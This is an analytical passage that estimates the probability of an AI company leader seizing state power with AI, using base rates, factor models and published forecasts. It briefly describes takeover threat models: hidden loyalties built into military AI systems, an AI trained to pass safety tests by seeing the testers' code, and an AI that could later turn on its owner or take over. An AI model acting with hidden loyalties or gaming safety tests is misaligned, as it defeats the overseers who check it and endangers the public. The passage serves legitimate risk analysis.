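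Fraud could help predict a seizure of power even though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for one. Most coup leaders were army officers who never ran a company, and many executives who deceived investors only wanted to save their company or their job. Smoking is also neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer, yet doctors know it predicts the disease well because they followed smokers and nonsmokers for decades. Nobody has compared honest and dishonest executives who had a real chance to take over a state, so the likelihood ratio of fraud is unknown.

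80,000 Hours thinks that people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits. Even if most of them would commit fraud, it doesn't follow that many people who commit fraud would seize power.

### How many dishonest leaders would go further

Most leaders who deceive investors would presumably stop well short of a coup, and a few who never deceive investors might attempt one. The share of leaders who would seize power if they could is therefore a sum of two parts:

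P(willing) = P(deceiver) × P(willing, given deceiver) + P(non-deceiver) × P(willing, given non-deceiver)

Only the share of deceivers can be estimated from fraud data. The other numbers in this table are invented.

| Leaders who deceive investors | Willing to seize power, among deceivers | Willing, among the others | Willing, among all leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 5% | 1% | 1.8% |
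| 10% | 50% | 1% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 25% | 5% | 7.0% |

Doubling the fraud rate raises the result only from 1.4% to 1.8%, while changing the guesses about who would seize power can make it four or five times as large. In the first row, deceivers are five times as willing as other leaders to seize power but make up only 36% of those who would, because they are far outnumbered. Measuring fraud more precisely would therefore hardly improve an estimate of leaders' willingness to seize power.

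### Chief executives who never tried

The best evidence against the argument for transfer is that chief executives almost never try to take over states. Suppose researchers checked 500 large American companies over 25 years, a total of 12,500 executive-years, and found no attempt to seize control of the government. The true yearly rate could be zero, but it could also be low enough for 12,500 executive-years to pass without an attempt. The highest rate that leaves a 5% chance of finding nothing is the solution to

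(1 − p)¹²⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3/12,500, or 0.024% a year. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. If an event never happens in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n.

At a rate of 0.024% per leader per year, the chance that at least one of eight AI company leaders would try to seize power within ten years is about 1.9%. That is an upper limit, and the true figure could be much lower. On this evidence, fraud is far more common than attempted coups.

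But the limit doesn't apply to AI company leaders, because the 500 executives didn't have the means to take over a state. The head of a supermarket chain, for example, has no soldiers, and his employees would report him to the police if he asked them to occupy a ministry.

Suppose that a real opportunity comes up only once in 10,000 executive-years. Researchers would then expect 1.25 opportunities in the whole sample. If 1% of executives would take one, the chance of seeing no attempts is 99%. If 10% would, the chance is 88%, and if every executive would, it is still 29%. Seeing no attempts therefore makes it less likely that every executive would take the opportunity, but researchers could hardly use it to tell 1% from 10%.

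A few executives in the past had the means to seize power. In 1911 Samuel Zemurray, an American who ran a banana company, financed an armed expedition that helped return a former president of Honduras to power. The new government then gave his company valuable concessions. We can't calculate a rate from one famous case, because nobody has counted the executives who could have done the same and chose not to.

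Skeptics can point out that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, even though generals there have always had weapons, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. A general can't stage a coup if his soldiers refuse to follow him, but 80,000 Hours argues that advanced AI could remove this protection by letting a small group act without other people's help. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that a group with exclusive access to such systems could use them for political strategy, propaganda and finding legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. Stix and colleagues warn that rapid AI progress inside a company could let it accumulate power undetected.

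If these forecasts are right, the record of past chief executives is a poor guide to what AI company leaders would do, but it is a good guide, and the risk is tiny, if AI never gives anyone such an advantage. Much of the disagreement about the risk is therefore about what AI will be able to do, which evidence about executives' honesty can't settle.

### People who already have the means

Heads of government are a useful comparison because they often have an opportunity to take more power than the law gives them. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), Mila Versteeg and colleagues found that about a third of the leaders who reached their term limits since 2000 tried to stay longer. That is far above the rate of fraud among chief executives, and it suggests that the desire to keep power isn't rare among people who already have it.

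A third is probably too high for AI company leaders. Presidents have chosen a career in politics, and many of those who tried to stay in office led countries with weak courts. Some also feared prosecution after leaving office. Keeping a position is easier than taking one by force or deception. Many of these leaders also used constitutional amendments or court rulings, so not every case was a seizure of power outside lawful process. The tycoons who led governments are a closer comparison in some ways because they had run companies first, but there are only seven of them.

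### Opportunity, willingness and success

It helps to split the probability of a seizure of power by an AI company leader into three factors:

P(seizure) = P(opportunity) × P(willing, given an opportunity) × P(success, given an attempt)

Opportunity is the chance that some leader gains AI systems powerful enough to make an attempt to seize power realistic. It depends on how far AI advances, whether one company gets well ahead of its rivals, and what governments let its leader control, none of which fraud data measure.

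Willingness is the chance that this particular leader would use the opportunity. Fraud data inform only this factor, and only weakly. Other evidence may be just as relevant. Emails disclosed in Musk v. OpenAI show that fear of an AI dictatorship helped shape OpenAI's nonprofit structure. In one email, quoted by the AI Futures Project, Ilya Sutskever objected to a structure in which the email's recipient "could become a dictator if you chose to". The email is evidence that a colleague worried about the opportunity, not that anyone wanted to use it.

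The success of a seizure of power depends heavily on armies and governments. Davidson doubts that one general AI model will directly control every drone and robot. He expects hundreds of specialized military systems, so a plotter's AI would have to build hidden control into many of them while contractors checked the designs and the military looked for foreign spies. He thinks this might be impossible. The likelihood of detecting fraud doesn't help predict whether such a plot would be detected, because hidden loyalties in an AI system could be much easier or much harder to find than fraud.

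Suppose the chance of an opportunity is 20% and an attempt would succeed 30% of the time. With the 1.4% willingness from the first row of the earlier table, the probability of a seizure is

0.20 × 0.014 × 0.30 ≈ 0.0008

or about 0.08%. Doubling the fraud rate raises this to 0.11%. Tripling the chance of an opportunity raises it to 0.25%. These are invented numbers, but they show why a forecaster should spend more time on AI progress than on executives' accounts.

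The factors also affect one another. A leader who expects to succeed is more likely to try, so better AI could increase both opportunity and willingness. Fear of the AI could reduce willingness. The AI Futures Project points out that an AI system loyal to the chief executive would look the same from the outside as one that was using him and planned to turn on him later. This should frighten a careful leader, but it might not frighten someone who thinks as little about consequences as many of Soltes's executives claimed to have done.

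### Published estimates

No published estimate of the likelihood of a seizure of power comes from a count of past cases. The most relevant estimate is in Alex Kastner's October 2025 scenario for the AI Futures Project. Davidson gave estimates in the AXRP interview and in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey that asked AI experts about a related danger.

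| Source | Event | Estimate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A chief executive uses AI to become dictator | 2% to 20% | AI systems do not take over themselves |
| AXRP | An AI-enabled coup in the United States, by anyone | About 10% | No period given |
| The Cognitive Revolution | The same | About 10%, or 2% from political trends without AI | Within 30 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Two of today's eight largest democracies become authoritarian | About 25% | By 2040, if AI progress is rapid |

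The AI Futures Project's 2% to 20% is a range of guesses by its team members, not a confidence interval, and the post doesn't explain how they arrived at them. The range covers only a seizure of power by a single chief executive, and the team thinks the probability would be higher if it included small groups. It also assumes that AI systems don't take over first. For someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that they will, the overall range is 1.4% to 14%.

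If a leader has a 20% chance of getting an opportunity to seize power and a 30% chance of succeeding, an overall estimate of 2% implies a 33% chance that the leader is willing to try. With those values, the overall chance can't exceed 6%, even if every leader is willing. Anyone who estimates 20% must therefore think that opportunity, success or both are much more likely.

Davidson called his 10% "very made up". He put the chance of a company executive deciding to do something egregious at about 40%, and the chance of the plan then working at about 40%. Multiplying them gives 16%, and he added that the figure might need to be higher because a president could also stage a coup. The first 40% covers all executives together, so the chance for any one of them can be much lower. If six leaders each had an independent 8% chance of taking such a step, the chance that at least one would is about 40%.

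His 30-year estimate is five times what he would give for existing political trends alone, so most of it comes from his view of AI. When asked about the next five years, he said he thought there was a risk but gave no figure. Spread evenly over 30 years, 10% is about 1.7% per five-year period. But he expects the danger to depend on when AI can automate AI research, so an even spread probably misrepresents his view.

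The 25% figure is about countries, not companies. An elected president could turn a democracy into an autocracy without help from any AI company leader, so the figure can't be compared with the other three. Without assuming rapid progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's post asked how its scenario would change if two or three companies were equally capable and only some had power-hungry leaders. More companies would increase the chance that at least one leader was willing to seize power, but would also give that leader rivals who could expose or resist him. The reader also asked about a president taking the chief executive's place in the scenario. A president could be more dangerous because he already commands the military.

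The political part of the scenario is also open to doubt. In it, the chief executive rises largely because his AI quietly promotes favorable stories about him and undermines his opponents. If he began with a 0.1% chance of dominating the government, and this manipulation multiplied his odds by ten, he would have only about a 1% chance. A far more capable AI might raise his chances much further, but manipulation on that scale would be harder to hide from the people losing power.

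Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, is skeptical that a company leader could carry it out. He argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that the chief executive would have to conspire with members of the alignment team (who train the AI to behave as intended) and the security staff. He compares this to a hospital chief executive getting doctors to kill his political enemies through deliberate medical errors, and concludes that such conspiracies are rare and difficult. He is more worried about a government seizing power.

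Large frauds show that executives can sometimes recruit accomplices, as Bankman-Fried did at FTX. But people who would falsify accounts to save a company might refuse to help overthrow a government. A better reply to Alexander is that AI could reduce the number of accomplices needed. The fictional chief executive has AI do the technical work and asks only a few compliant employees for access, without telling them why. Forethought considers leaders within AI projects the greatest source of this danger, especially once they have replaced their employees with AI systems loyal to them. Davidson adds that people who set an AI's goals could also teach it to pass the safety tests if they can see the testing team's code, so he wants companies to keep the two teams apart.

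Power might also become concentrated without a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar emphasized gradual changes over deliberate power grabs. For example, governments might come to depend on a few AI companies for most of their tax revenue, and voters might rely on those companies' AI systems for advice. No leader would have to decide to seize power, so even a perfect measure of leaders' willingness to do so would not capture this danger.
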